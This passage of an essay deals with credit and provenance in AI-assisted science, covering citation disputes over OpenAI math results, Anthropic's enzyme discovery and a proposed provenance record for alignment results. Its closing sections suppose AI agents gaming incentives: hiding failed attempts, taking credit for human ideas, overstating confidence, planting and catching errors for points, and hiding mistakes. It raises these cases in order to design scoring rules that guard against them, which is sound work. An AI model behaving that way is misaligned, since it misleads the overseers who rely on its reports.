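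A company can accept responsibility for correctness and still give too little credit to others. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of OpenAI's ten results used recent ideas without citing them properly. One, on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator but presented it as new, which Miller calls research misconduct. The other, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit those ideas in the paper and blames the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that the ten problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later corrected the wording.

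Others want to change how people get credit. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes crediting only the parts of a paper that standard AI tools could not reproduce, even if a human did the rest by hand. This could help a hiring committee, but an author's credit would depend on which tools existed when the committee met. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and mentoring, where people can show that they understand the subject. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI, and opens the paper with one that names the model and four things the model did, such as finding examples and helping with the bibliography. Readers learn more from this short account than they would from seeing an AI listed as an author.

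### Who found the enzyme system?

A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to reconstruct who did what. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had discovered a set of enzymes and repeated DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout of the repeats resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the find to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

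In 21 hours, about 950 agents collected more than 200,000 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. Human scientists then tested one system in the laboratory and found that its repeats are copied into short RNA molecules during an infection, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that a team there had studied the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre expressed concern to The New York Times that Anthropic had trained later models on this information.

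Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and did not give its molecular biology team access to those conversations. Mestre later told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding", but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and said there was no way to demonstrate it. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre thought it more plausible that people and earlier knowledge had guided the search more than Anthropic implied.

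Anthropic's own descriptions of Claude's role differ slightly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report, which has six authors, all from Anthropic, says that the search ran without human intervention, but the authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

Both sides may be right. The Copenhagen team could have seen the repeats first, and the agents could have found them again in public data. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. Dated drafts could show when the Copenhagen team made its discovery, but not whether any of it reached the agents. Logs of the search could help settle that by showing what the agents read and who directed them. Outsiders would still have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the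 model had learned in training, which the logs would not show.

### A provenance record for one result

Software can prevent much of this uncertainty by keeping a record during the work. Reed and colleagues' system for physics agents saves each experiment with its exact code, settings, input data and software environment. It also records whether a number came from the literature, a user, a measurement, a simulation or a calculation. Each leading result is labeled with how the agents verified it, and a script prevents them from promoting a result that a check has refuted.

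The record for an alignment result needs additional fields, because people may use the result in a safety assessment. The table shows a record for a hypothetical result in which an agent finds a way to make a model less sycophantic.

| Field | Entry in the example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Sycophantic answers fell from 40% to 28% on 1,000 questions, in one model with four billion parameters | Agent, with a person's approval |
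| Agent | Model version, instructions, tools and session numbers | Software |
| Human direction | Who chose the question and the score; every prompt; two later interventions | Software |
| Sources of the idea | Two papers and a post by another agent; what the agent searched for earlier work, and when | Agent, then a second agent checks |
| Code and settings | Exact version, software environment and random seeds | Software |
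| Data | Version of each dataset, permission to use it, and whether the model may have seen it in training | Software and the data's owner |
| Attempts | 63 methods tried, with all their scores; one use of the held-out test | Software |
| Side effects | Ability to follow instructions fell by 3 points; the test could detect a fall of 2 | Software |
| Dependencies | Version 7 of the scoring program; assumes "the model did not recognize the test" | Software lists programs, agent lists assumptions |
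| Checks | Three new seeds; a repeat by another company's model; no test yet on a larger model | Reviewers |
| Objections | One closed; one open, "the test may reward vague answers" | Reviewers |
| Responsibility | The person who approved the result and the office that can withdraw it | Those people sign |
| Status | "Candidate mitigation", in force; the date and reason for every change | The office |

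Software fills in many of the fields so that the agent can't leave out failed attempts or describe a human's idea as its own. The agent must still name its assumptions and the sources of its idea, so these fields are the most likely to be wrong. A second agent from another company could search the literature for the same idea, as a referee would. If OpenAI had run a thorough search like this in August, it might have found Miller's paper before Miller found OpenAI's.

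Records of a single result can't show what the model learned in training, so the developer could keep a searchable index of each model version's training data and let a trusted outsider query it. In the enzyme dispute, such an index would have let someone search for phrases from the Copenhagen drafts without Anthropic publishing anyone's conversations. A match would have been strong evidence for Mestre's concern, while finding none would have been weaker evidence against it, because a model can also learn from a paraphrase.

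Most readers need only the claim, the checks, the open objections and the names of the people responsible. The other fields are for reviewers and for anyone who later has to trace an error.

### Credit for errors, failures and dull work

Agents don't need credit as a reason to do dull work, because an organization can assign it to them. But the organization still has to decide which model versions to keep using, and it will choose the wrong ones if it uses the wrong measure. Suppose two versions each try 100 methods. Version A reports 10 successes, of which 9 hold up when others repeat them. Version B reports 20, of which 9 hold up. An organization that counts reported successes will choose B, although B produced the same number of real successes as A and 10 more false leads.

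One remedy is to have agents state how likely each result is to hold up, and to score the forecast. A common rule sets the penalty at

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the result holds up and 0 if it does not. Take a result that really has a 60% chance. An agent that says 60% has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. An agent that says 90% has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, so exaggeration does not pay. An agent could still do well by testing only the obvious, so the organization should compare versions on the same set of questions.

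Agents that catch errors should also get credit, but a poorly designed rule would reward them for creating errors to catch. If finding a mistake earns one point and making one carries no penalty, an author and a reviewer that are copies of the same model can earn points forever by planting and catching errors. If the author loses a point for each mistake, the pair gains nothing. The organization should also waive most of the penalty when an agent promptly reports its own error, because otherwise agents would learn to hide their mistakes.

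Replications should earn the same credit whether they confirm a result or contradict it, or agents will learn to look for whichever outcome earns more. The simplest way to do this is to set the credit from the study's plan, before the study runs. A reviewer can check that the study is large enough to detect the claimed effect and that its method really differs from the original. Credit for negative results can be set the same way. An agent could produce many failures by testing implausible ideas badly, so a failure should count only if the idea was plausible and the test would have revealed a success. This would also cover work that ATLAS finds hard to credit, such as a sound design that was passed over for a better one.

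The people in the organization still have careers, and if promotions go to those whose agents announce discoveries, few will volunteer to maintain the scoring program or review other teams' results. The organization could borrow the rule that ATLAS uses for conference talks and require each team to do a minimum amount of checking before it may submit its own results for full review. The provenance records would show who had done this checking, including reviewers whose objections kept a bad result from appearing.
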